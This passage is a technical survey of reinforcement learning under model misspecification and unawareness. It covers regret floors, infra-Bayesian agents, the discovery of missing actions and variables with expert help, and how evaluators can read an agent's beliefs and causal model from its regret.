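Dai and colleagues place this outcome outside the Berk–Nash framework because neither the agent's beliefs nor its actions settle. A Berk–Nash equilibrium does exist here, in which the agent takes A 20.4% of the time and gives the two models equal probability. This equilibrium correctly predicts how often the agent takes each action, but the real agent's beliefs keep changing. At the equilibrium belief, the agent expects to earn 0.40 from either action but earns only 0.34 on average.

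All of this regret is decision loss, because the agent could always take B and one of its own models recommends doing so. By contrast, a delivery robot that has already settled on the outdoor route still loses 1.8 a day because it cannot represent rain. Both regret curves are straight lines, so the curve alone does not show whether the agent needs a richer model or a better way of using the ones it has.

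Sometimes the direction of a model's error determines whether cycling is possible. Dai and colleagues consider a firm that chooses between two prices using two demand models, both with the wrong slope. Suppose the firm underestimates how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Sales at the high price can then be lower than either model predicts, which favours the model that recommends the low price. Sales at the low price can be higher than either model predicts, which favours the model that recommends the high price, so the firm may switch prices forever. If the firm overestimates the effect of price, it settles on one price. With many candidate models, the agent is less likely to keep switching among all of them, and it usually settles on one or keeps switching among a few.

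### Floors proportional to model error

Other researchers have worked out how large such a regret floor can be when the agent's models are only approximately right. In a linear bandit, the agent predicts each action's reward from d known features of the action. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, suppose that the best linear prediction is wrong by at most ε for every action. With k actions and n steps, they prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order

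√(dn log k) + εn√d log n

The first term of the regret bound is sublinear in time, while the second is proportional to misspecification times time. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors when k is comparable to n.

The factor √d arises because it is hard to search with a slightly wrong model. In the worst case, the agent must try nearly every action to find one whose reward is within a small multiple of ε of the best. If it accepts an error about √d times as large, it needs to try only slightly more than d actions, up to a constant factor.

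Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, extend the result to agents that make a series of decisions in each episode. They measure misspecification by the inherent Bellman error I, the largest error that remains when the agent approximates a Bellman update of one of its value functions by another function in its class. If an episode has only one decision, I is simply the largest error in predicted reward. The regret after K episodes is then at most of order

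d√K + √d × I × K

up to logarithms. For longer episodes, both terms add up over the decisions. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so for some sets of problems, every algorithm has regret of this order on at least one problem. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a similar lower bound for MDPs whose rewards and transitions are approximately linear.

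A floor of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose there are 25 features and the misspecification is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per episode is 25/√K + 0.05:

| Episodes | Part due to learning | Floor | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 40,000 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 250,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

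After 10,000 episodes, five-sixths of the regret would still be due to learning. An evaluator who stopped there would see the regret curve flattening as expected.

These bounds require the model to be nearly right for every action, or for every state and action. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the error be small on average over the states and actions that a policy visits. Their bound still contains K times the error, but the model can be completely wrong about states and actions that no policy is likely to visit. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies agents whose objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy. The extra term in its bound is proportional to time times the square of the misspecification, so halving the misspecification cuts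 this term to a quarter.

An agent can have sublinear regret even when its model is wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) shows this for models that may be very wrong about bad actions, provided that the error shrinks in proportion as an action's expected reward approaches that of the best action. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies sets of badly misspecified problems on which standard algorithms also have sublinear regret. The lower bounds show that some wrong models make linear regret unavoidable, but an evaluator has to check whether a particular model is one of them.

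### The infra-Bayesian reply

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes infra-Bayesianism as one way to learn when no exact model is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can use sets of models without assigning probabilities to their members. It chooses the policy whose worst case over the set is best.

The agent in the cycling example might believe only that A succeeds with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and B between 0.3 and 0.5. B has the better worst case, so the agent always takes B. The true rates, 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, match neither of the original models but lie within these ranges, so the agent is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.3. It earns 0.35 and has no regret.

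The agent is guaranteed a minimum level of reward, but its regret can still be high. If A's true rate were 0.5, which is also within the range, the agent would keep taking B and lose 0.15 per step. If the true rates lay outside the ranges, it would have no guarantee. The advantage of using ranges is that they are easier to get right than exact rates.

Infra-Bayesian agents also need a different update rule. When an observation rules out some possible histories, a Bayesian agent discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a fixed offset equal to the value they would have contributed. Without this offset, the worst-case environment might change after the observation, and the agent could abandon a plan it had judged best at the start.

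*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with no changing state and finitely many outcomes. In a check on four bandits, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when given a single probabilistic belief instead of a set. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets the rewards according to the policy it expects the agent to follow. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the full structure of the problem and had nothing to learn.

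In another experiment, one arm's success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 at each step, and the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the arm with the higher minimum. Its regret could be at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent whose prior led it to choose the other arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm as theirs, so this result shows the danger of a bad prior more than a general weakness of Bayesian agents.

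The most informative experiment used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case across safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The table shows results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

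| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the large losses of the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, and did as well as the one with the right prior. But its caution led to much higher regret when nearly all worlds were safe. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 wrong choices, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. The reported losses imply that each use of the trapped arm adds 9.6 on average. Always avoiding the higher-reward arm therefore loses less on average than always using it only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

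The experiment did not test a learner whose models were all wrong, because both Bayesian agents had the true world among their hypotheses. The overconfident agent would have learned that its world was risky after a single loss of 1,000, so its regret would have levelled off in a longer run. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear. Kosoy likewise discusses bounds with a linear term that grows with the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. Restating these bounds in infra-Bayesian terms does not remove the linear term.

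### Slow learning or a permanent floor

To tell the two apart, an evaluator can compare the average regret after K episodes, r(K), with the average after four times as many. If the part due to learning shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, it halves over this period while the floor stays the same, so

floor = 2r(4K) − r(K)

In the 25-feature example, the figures for 10,000 and 40,000 episodes give 2 × 0.175 − 0.30 = 0.05, which is correct even though most of the regret at that point is still due to learning.

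If learning is slower than this, the formula gives a floor where none exists. For example, if average regret shrank at the rate of the bound that Plaut and colleagues proved for ten-dimensional states, the formula would attribute 88% of it to a floor. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with larger values of K, because the estimate stays roughly constant if the floor is real and keeps falling if it is not. If the agent can add variables to its model, its average regret may also drop suddenly below a real floor.

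Small floors are hard to detect from rewards alone. In the cycling example, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.47, so it takes about 9,000 steps to estimate a floor of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005. An evaluator who knows the true success rates can get a more precise estimate by multiplying the fraction of steps on which the agent takes A by 0.05. The evaluator should also plot runs separately. In the self-confirming example, each run ends up with a floor of either 0 or 0.05, but the average over many runs lies somewhere in between.

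The evaluator has to compare the models' predictions with the results to find out whether the models are wrong. The agent's posterior only compares the models with one another, so it can give one of them a probability of nearly 1 even when all of them fit badly. After 1,000 trials of action A, the success rate will be close to 30%. The B-model predicts 20%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the A-model predicts 60%, so the data clearly refute both.

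However, a permanent floor on regret does not prove that the models are wrong. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that correctly believes outcomes follow a straight line plus noise, and has to learn the intercept and slope. For example, an advertiser runs a campaign of size x, which costs x²/2 and brings in average sales of 10 + 2x. The best choice is x = 2, for an average profit of 12. If the advertiser believes that average sales are 11 + x, it chooses x = 1 and expects to sell 12. It does sell 12 on average, so nothing seems wrong, but its average profit is only 11.5.

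Noise will slightly change the advertiser's beliefs and therefore its spending, but these small changes in spending provide too little information about the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that if spending responds smoothly to beliefs about the slope, then for almost every possible true line, the advertiser fails to learn it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that even agents that value information for its future use can fail to learn in this way, unless they are infinitely patient.

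The evaluator can test for this by making the agent vary its actions at random for a while. The advertiser would learn the true slope and keep most of the benefit afterwards. The cycling agent would also seem to improve at first. If it had to take each action half the time for 1,000 steps, it would become almost certain of the B-model and then choose B every time. But B's results would slowly restore its belief in the A-model, and after roughly 1,450 more steps it would start trying A again.

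## Testing agents that do not know what they are missing

Varying its actions at random helps the advertiser because it already knows every action it can take. A delivery robot whose model contains only the covered route has no other route to try, and it cannot learn from data on that route that an outdoor route exists. To test such an agent, an evaluator has to know how the agent could discover what its model lacks. Researchers have modelled this discovery in three ways: the agent searches for missing actions, an expert points out the agent's mistakes, or the agent happens to reach states that its model did not include.

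### Searching for missing actions

Halpern and colleagues add a special "explore" action to the MDP. Exploring leaves the state unchanged, and each try has some chance of revealing an action that the agent was unaware of. They write D(j, t) for the probability that try number t succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. D rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each spot they rule out leaves fewer to check. D is constant if the agent tests possible actions at random. For a mathematician looking for a proof, D probably falls, because repeated failure suggests that further tries will fail too.

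An agent in this model suspects that it lacks some actions but does not know which ones. Halpern and colleagues do not consider an agent without this suspicion, because it would never explore.

Suppose the delivery robot knows the covered route, worth 6 a day, and has yet to discover the outdoor route, worth 7. Let the chance of discovery on try t be 1/(t+1)², so the first tries succeed with probability 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The probability that the first t tries all fail is

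(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t+2) / (2(t+1))

Each factor 1 − 1/(k+1)² equals k/(k+1) times (k+2)/(k+1), so nearly all the terms in the product cancel. The product is 0.75 after one try, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to one half. However long the robot explores, it is more likely than not to miss the outdoor route, so no algorithm can give it an expected reward above 6.5 a day, even if the robot knows that exactly one action is missing and that this action is worth 7.

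In general, the outcome depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, which is about 0.64 in this example. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, the agent may never find the missing action, and no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal reward. If the sum is infinite, the chance that the agent has still not found the action falls to zero, because it is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum over the tries so far. The agent can then learn to behave near-optimally, but the time this takes depends on how fast the sum grows.

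| Chance of discovery on try t | Chance that t tries all fail | Tries for 90% success | Tries for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.99ᵗ | 230 | 459 |
| 1/(t+1) | 1/(t+1) | 9 | 99 |
| Roughly 1/(t ln t) for large t | 1/(1 + ln(t+1)) | about 8,100 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t+1)² | (t+2)/(2(t+1)) | never | never |

Halpern and colleagues prove that learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, as it does in the first two rows. In the third row, the sum grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm, and learning takes exponential time. An evaluator could watch the agent in that row for years without telling it apart from the one in the last row.

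Their algorithm, URMAX, extends R-MAX. It explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, a constant 1% chance of discovery and δ = 0.05, this takes 439 tries. URMAX can start with low guesses for the number of states, the number of actions and the largest reward, and raise them as it goes. However, it must be given D, and an agent that overestimates D will stop exploring too early.

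A search that finds no new actions is hard to interpret if the agent doesn't know how many could be missing. In their proofs, Halpern and colleagues assume that having more undiscovered actions never makes discovery harder, but they also consider a case in which it does. In that case, the chance of a discovery on try t with j actions missing is D(j, t) = 1/(t+j), so the chance that t tries all fail is j/(t+j). Suppose an agent has explored 1,000 times and found nothing. If between one and ten actions were missing, the chance of this was at most 1%, so an agent that knows it could be missing no more than ten has probably found everything. But if 9,000 were missing, the chance was 90%. In this example, an agent that knows an upper limit on the number of actions can learn to act near-optimally, while one without a limit may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum.

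### A robot that learns to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the model to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away. Each action was a sequence of four joint movements lasting about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. With three possible positions for each of six leg joints, there were 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, actions. Random testing has a constant chance of finding a useful one, so the sum of discovery probabilities is infinite and the theory guarantees eventual success. But trying every action once would take more than 4,000 years in real time.

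The researchers ran three 24-hour trials. Two tested actions by brute force, with two or three positions per leg joint. In the third, which they called apprenticeship learning, a human expert gave hints beforehand: a sequence of joint directions resembling human walking, an action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too.

| Search | Potential actions | Useful actions found | Best average progress per action |
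|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, two positions | 17 million | 131 | 0.043 m |
| Brute force, three positions | 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 m |
| With an expert's hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 m |

All three searches found gaits that took the robot to the edge. A baseline that tried random sequences of actions found none, and its robot travelled at most 0.34 metres before falling. Another baseline, which repeated each useful action in turn, found one gait, but it was more than ten times slower than the best gait in the table, in which the robot walked backwards.

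Each condition had only one trial, and the expert's version also allowed more ankle positions, so the benefit of the hints themselves is uncertain. Nobody knew the optimal policy, so the researchers could not calculate regret. Instead, they compared their best gait, reported as 0.084 metres per second, with the fastest known gait for this robot, at 0.341 metres per second. But they also report the figure as 0.084 metres per half-second action, which would be about twice as fast.

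Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent even less to start with. Their policy receives no list of actions and no information about their type or range. It produces strings of bytes, a decoder turns each string into a number, a list or some other value, and the environment accepts or rejects that value. They trained the policy three times on each of three tasks: fetching a key and opening a door, crossing a grid, and balancing a pole on a cart. In the grid task, which required a list of two numbers, the environment accepted only about 1% of what the policy produced during training, yet the policy learned to reach the goal in all three runs.

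Training stopped once the policy had succeeded in 16 of its last 20 episodes (80%). With its weights frozen, it then succeeded in 36 of 60 episodes with the door, 50 of 60 on the grid and 29 of 60 with the pole. The frozen tests are the ones to report. The experiment also made searching safe, because a rejected value reduced the policy's reward by 0.1 but left the environment unchanged. A physical robot that tries an unsuitable movement may fall over.

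### An expert with limited patience

In Innes and Lascarides's model, the agent may lack variables as well as actions, and an expert who knows the whole environment helps it to find them. The expert does not correct every mistake. She speaks only when three conditions hold:

1. More than μ steps have passed since she last gave advice.
2. Her estimate of the agent's policy error since then is above a tolerance β, or the current episode has lasted more than κ steps.
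3. Some other action would have been better than the one the agent just took.

For an unfinished episode, she assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on, which makes her estimate generous. She then names the better action, but not the circumstances that make it better. If the action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its model. The agent also adopts a working rule to take that action whenever its known variables have the same values again.

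The agent discovers missing variables through errors in its working rule. Suppose the delivery robot takes the covered route on a dry day, and the expert says the outdoor route would have been better. The next day the robot goes outdoors in the rain, and she says the covered route would have been better. The robot represents both days as "at the depot", so it has two contradictory rules for one situation. Since it assumes the expert is right, it concludes that the two days differed in some way it cannot represent. It asks for a variable that had different values on the two days, and she answers "rain". The robot drops the contradictory rules but keeps the weaker conclusion that each route is better in some real state.

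The expert doesn't have to name every difference. If she answered "the day of the week", that would remove the contradiction only until she gave opposite advice for a dry Monday and a wet Monday.

The agent also infers that a variable is missing when it gets different rewards in what looks like the same state. It then asks the expert which other variable affects the reward. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent eventually learns the correct reward for every state it can reach with the actions it knows. But if the rewards contained even slight noise, the agent would keep asking about variables that do not exist.

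When an agent discovers a new variable, such as rain, it cannot go back and check whether it rained on past days. Innes and Lascarides's agent discards its old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as a starting point. For each variable it already knew, it gives 90% of the probability to its old explanations and 10% to versions that include rain. It then updates these probabilities as new data arrive.

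The agent's average policy error provably settles at or below β, the expert's tolerance, eventually, as long as every variable affects the best action in at least one situation. The agent might not discover everything, because an expert with a tolerance of 2 has no lasting reason to correct a delivery robot whose policy error is 1.8. She may still speak up by chance, since after ten days on the outdoor route there is a 35% probability that unusually wet weather has brought the robot's average reward more than 2 below the optimal 8.8.

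### The umbrella

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems. In Coffee-Robot, a robot buys coffee and takes it to its owner, and the robot gets wet if it goes through the rain without an umbrella. In Factory, an agent shapes, paints and connects two parts to make a product of the required quality.

| | Coffee-Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 6 | 14 |
| Actions | 4 | 14 |
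| State-action pairs | 256 | 774,144 |
| Variable known at the start | Whether the owner has coffee | Whether the parts are connected |
| Actions known at the start | Move | Bolt, glue and two kinds of drilling |
| Steps per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs | 50 | 20 |

The standard agent's expert had a tolerance of 0.1. Two other agents had experts with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.5, and a fourth restarted its learning after every discovery. Every agent except the random baseline took a random action 10% of the time, so the baseline that knew the optimal policy scored slightly below the optimum.

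In both problems, the standard agent converged on optimal behaviour. The agent that restarted after each discovery was slower, so keeping the old conclusions helped. In Factory, 10,000 steps are enough to try only about 1% of the state-action pairs, and the agent succeeded because it learned which variables affect which others instead of treating every state separately.

The score was a running total in which a reward from 100 steps earlier counted for 37% as much as a new one. It therefore shows how well an agent was doing at each point in the run. To measure the total reward lost during learning, an evaluator would need to add up the undiscounted losses.

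In Coffee-Robot, the tolerant expert never told the agent that it could pick up an umbrella. The agent had learned to fetch the coffee, and the umbrella would have raised its reward only slightly, so its policy error stayed within the expert's tolerance. Its final policy was marginally worse than the standard agent's, and its cumulative reward was almost the same. An evaluator could not have told from the reward curve that the agent was unaware of a quarter of the available actions.

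More time would not have helped this agent, because it chose its random actions only from those it already knew. Unexplained rewards can lead an agent to ask about a variable, such as whether it is wet, but in this method only the expert's advice can reveal an action. Innes and Lascarides found the missing action because they also recorded which variables and actions each agent knew. More tolerant experts revealed fewer variables and actions. In Factory, where there was more to discover, tolerance also had a larger effect on how quickly the agent approached the optimum.

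### States that nobody anticipated

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that knows all its actions but only some of the states. When it enters an unknown state, it adds that state to its model and sets its starting value to the average estimated value of the states it already knows. If the known states have values of 2, 4 and 6, the new one starts at 4.

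The learning algorithm is optimistic. It keeps an upper limit on the value of every state and favors actions with high limits. A new state's limit is the average of the existing limits, which is valid only if the state's true value is no higher. The paper therefore assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state has an optimal value above the average for the known states, an assumption it calls the "homeland condition".

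Violating the condition could do lasting damage because the algorithm never raises a state's limit. If the agent finds a state worth 10 when the average limit is 4, it will keep undervaluing the actions that lead there. The danger is smaller early in learning, when all the limits are still close to the highest possible value. But the condition rules out discoveries that are better than most of what the agent knows, and such discoveries are a major reason to worry about unawareness.

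With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

up to logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the bound for the same algorithm when the agent knows every state from the start, and the third is the price of unawareness. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as matching the best existing methods. The growth with T does match, but the third term is √(HS/A) times the first, so it is no larger only if there are at least HS actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, it is 16 times larger. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound in this example falls below the largest possible regret only after about 1.8 million episodes, compared with about 440,000 without the third term.

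The proof also assumes that every action, in every state, has some minimum chance of leading to every other state. For a million episodes of 10 steps and a 5% chance that the bound fails, this minimum is about 0.04%. The agent then has at least a 98% chance of finding any given state within the first 1,000 episodes, whatever actions it takes. The minimum would have to be roughly twice as high to give the same chance of finding all 100 states, which the paper does not account for.

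In Halpern and colleagues' terms, this assumption keeps the chance of discovery above a fixed level, so the probabilities sum to infinity and the agent doesn't have to search. The assumption fails for a state behind a locked door that only one action opens. The paper supports its method with proofs rather than experiments, so we don't know how the averaging rule performs when either assumption fails.

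Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, suggest a different way to value the unknown. Their agent is unsure which causal model of the world is correct and suspects that the right one may not be among those it is considering. It assigns each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing a result that none of its models can explain, and it assigns a single value v* to being surprised in this way. The value of an action is then

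ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value according to the known models)

Suppose a familiar action is worth 6 in total and never brings surprises, while an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance of a surprise and is otherwise worth 4. If v* is the agent's guess at the value of a surprise, the agent tries the unfamiliar action only if 0.1v* + 0.9 × 4 is more than 6, which requires v* to be above 24. This rule allows for discoveries that are much better than average, but it depends on the agent's guess, so an evaluator should test how the agent behaves with several values of v*.

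### When the expert is wrong or has an interest

Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert never makes a mistake and always cooperates. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), a forerunner of their method, requires the expert's advice to be sincere, competent and relevant. The agent depends heavily on these assumptions because it treats every contradiction as proof of a missing variable. If the expert once recommended the wrong route by mistake, the robot would look for a variable to explain it.

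Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work, but related research suggests that the problem is serious. *Causal discovery using dynamically requested knowledge* (2023) simulated a sometimes mistaken person helping a program learn which variables cause which others. When the person supplied a mixture of required and forbidden links in advance and 10% of them were wrong, accuracy was on average only 0.005 higher than with no help, on a scale from 0 to 1. With more errors, the help made the results worse. Rong and colleagues also report that their walking robot did worse with bad hints than with brute force.

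*When to ASK* (2026) has an agent consult a language model only when it is unsure. This can limit the number of bad answers, but it has the same weakness as Plaut and colleagues' method, because an agent unaware of rain sees no reason to ask about it.

Experts can also have reasons to keep quiet. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, gives the example of an investor who is unaware that exchange rates can change and a broker who knows. Favourable and unfavourable rates are equally likely, and the payoffs are these:

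| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The unaware investor picks B, which is worth 3 on average to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would hold A when the rate is favourable and B when it is not. This would raise the investor's average to 5 but cut the broker's to 1, so the broker says nothing. A courier who might lose work to the delivery robot has a similar reason to keep quiet about the rain.

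In Piermont's solution, the investor commits to B unless the broker agrees to a replacement. The broker can then reveal the exchange rates without risk. The best plan the broker would accept is C at favourable rates and B at unfavourable ones, which gives the investor 4 and the broker 3. (The paper prints a different plan, which would give the investor only 2.) Piermont proves that any scheme that gets an expert to reveal everything is equivalent to a series of such offers. The investor gives up part of the gain to get the information, since full knowledge from the start would have been worth 5.

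### When nobody knows the true environment

Outside a constructed test, an action missing from both the expert's model and the evaluator's will not show up in any score.

A partial remedy is to remove several useful variables or actions from the agent's model of an environment the evaluator knows well, then record how many the agent recovers and how long each one takes. These times also give a rough estimate of the discovery probabilities that URMAX needs. If the agent finds 15 of 20 hidden actions in a month, the evaluator has some basis for predicting how it will do on similar ones. Actions that nobody has thought of may be much harder to find, so the estimate is probably too high.

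The evaluator can also check whether the agent's actions ever produce evidence against its model. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø contrast two cases. In the first, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people might breed them. The governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. The bounty instead brings more snakes and a payoff of −5, so the governor abandons both the model and the bounty. In the second, a tribe performs a ritual every morning, believing that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, so the tribe never learns that the ritual is unnecessary. An evaluator would have to make the tribe skip a morning to expose this mistake.

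### Awareness that shrinks

In all three models of unawareness, an agent keeps what it discovers. Zhu and colleagues state explicitly that a known state stays known. Agents that learn by adjusting the weights of a neural network may lose what they discover, because training that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They varied how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned it if the model made 4 or 16 attempts at each puzzle. When it appeared in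 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning also reduced the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

These models could always have chosen the hammer, so they were not unaware of it. But the result shows that a single discovery, which is enough in Halpern and colleagues' model, may not be enough for such an agent. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and the agent can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the outcome before training from the expected number of such groups. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch when that number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was 35 and a 90% chance when it was 80.

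An evaluator can use the same count to judge whether a failed run had a fair chance to succeed. At a rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four to eight times as much training, almost exactly as predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original training to have a 50% chance of learning it.

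## What regret reveals about the agent's model

For an evaluator who can't look inside an agent, average regret is a poor guide to what the agent knows. Suppose a delivery robot with no variable for rain moves to a city where it rains on only 2% of days. It goes outdoors every day and earns an average reward of 9.8 a day, while the optimal policy earns 9.92. Its average regret is only 0.12 a day, but it loses nothing on dry days and 6 on every rainy one.

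### Scoring by condition

Another robot could have the same average regret for a different reason. For example, its model might include rain, but it might take the covered route by mistake on 3% of dry days.

| Robot | Regret on dry days | Regret on rainy days | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of rain | 0 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Aware but careless | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The two robots can be distinguished only by measuring regret separately on dry and rainy days. If average regret is r and a condition occurs with probability P, regret in that condition can be as high as r/P. Here that bound is 0.12/0.02 = 6, which is also the most a robot can lose on a rainy day, so the average is consistent with any behavior in the rain.

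The evaluator should therefore report regret for each condition separately, along with the largest of these figures, which minimax-regret training is designed to reduce. Rare conditions also need deliberate tests, because a random 100-day test in this city has a 13% chance of containing no rain. In a simulator, the evaluator can make it rain. Changing the rewards can also expose gaps in the model. A larger penalty for getting wet would have revealed that the coffee-fetching robot's model omitted the option of picking up an umbrella.

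*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats distribution shifts as interventions, which alter one part of a causal model from outside and leave the rest unchanged. An evaluator with a causal model can then calculate a policy's value under a specified shift.

Low regret in a single condition is weak evidence that the agent's world model is accurate. A robot that always takes the covered route has zero regret on rainy days, even if its model doesn't include rain.

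### Reading a belief from a switch point

An evaluator can also learn how likely the agent thinks something is by varying a reward. Suppose the robot can't see the day's weather before it leaves, and the chance of a dry day is p. The outdoor route's average reward is then 10p. The evaluator varies the covered route's reward c, tells the robot its value each time and watches which route it takes. An ideal robot goes outdoors when c is below 10p and takes the covered route when c is above 10p. If p = 0.7, it switches at c = 7.

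Now suppose the evaluator knows only that the robot's regret is at most 0.5 a day at every value of c. The wrong route loses |10p − c|, so the robot can choose wrongly only when c is within 0.5 of 10p. If it switches at a reward of s, then

|10p − s| ≤ 0.5, and so |p − s/10| ≤ 0.05

If a robot switches at 6.8, even an evaluator with no weather records can therefore tell that the chance of dry weather is between 0.63 and 0.73.

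Switching to the covered route when it is worth 7 doesn't show that the robot has a variable for rain, because a robot that has only averaged its past outdoor rewards switches at the same point. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can raise the share of rainy days to 60% and tell the robot. A robot that understands the message now switches at 4. The averaging robot still switches at 7, so when the covered route is worth 6.9, it goes outdoors and loses an average of 2.9 a day. A regret bound of 0.5 that holds at both rain rates rules out the averaging robot.

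### Low regret across many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a general version of this result. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy determines an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. They make five main assumptions:

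- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment. The delivery robot's choice of route is an example.
- No single action is best in every state of the environment.
- The evaluator knows which variables exist and how they determine the reward.
- The agent knows what has changed.
- Its regret is at most δ under every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes or transforms a variable's value without reference to the other variables.

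Their proof uses switch points, but it mixes interventions instead of changing rewards. Suppose the evaluator leaves the weather alone on a randomly chosen share q of days and makes it rain on the rest. The robot knows q but can't see the day's weather. The outdoor route is worth 10pq and the covered route 6, so with p = 0.7 an ideal robot switches routes at q = 6/7. An evaluator who sees this switch can solve 10pq = 6 to get p = 0.7. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.5, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.93, so the estimate of p may be anything from 0.65 to 0.76.

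With several variables, the evaluator fixes all but one, measures the remaining variable's probabilities in this way, and repeats with other fixed values. If changing the fixed value of one variable changes the probabilities of another, the first is a cause of the second.

Suppose the robot can see puddles in the yard but not the sky. In ordinary service, it only needs to know that puddles and rain go together. If the evaluator hoses the yard every morning and tells the robot so, the puddles are no longer evidence about the weather, and the outdoor route is worth 7. A robot that doesn't know that rain causes puddles, and not the reverse, may still take the covered route and lose 1.0 a day.

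For an optimal agent, the recovered model is exact for every variable that affects the reward. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links but includes no false ones. The result holds for almost all environments, but fails in specially balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under these shifts.

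In tests of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, the recovered models became less accurate as the agents' regret rose. Even when regret was fairly high, the method identified the causal links much more accurately than guessing would.

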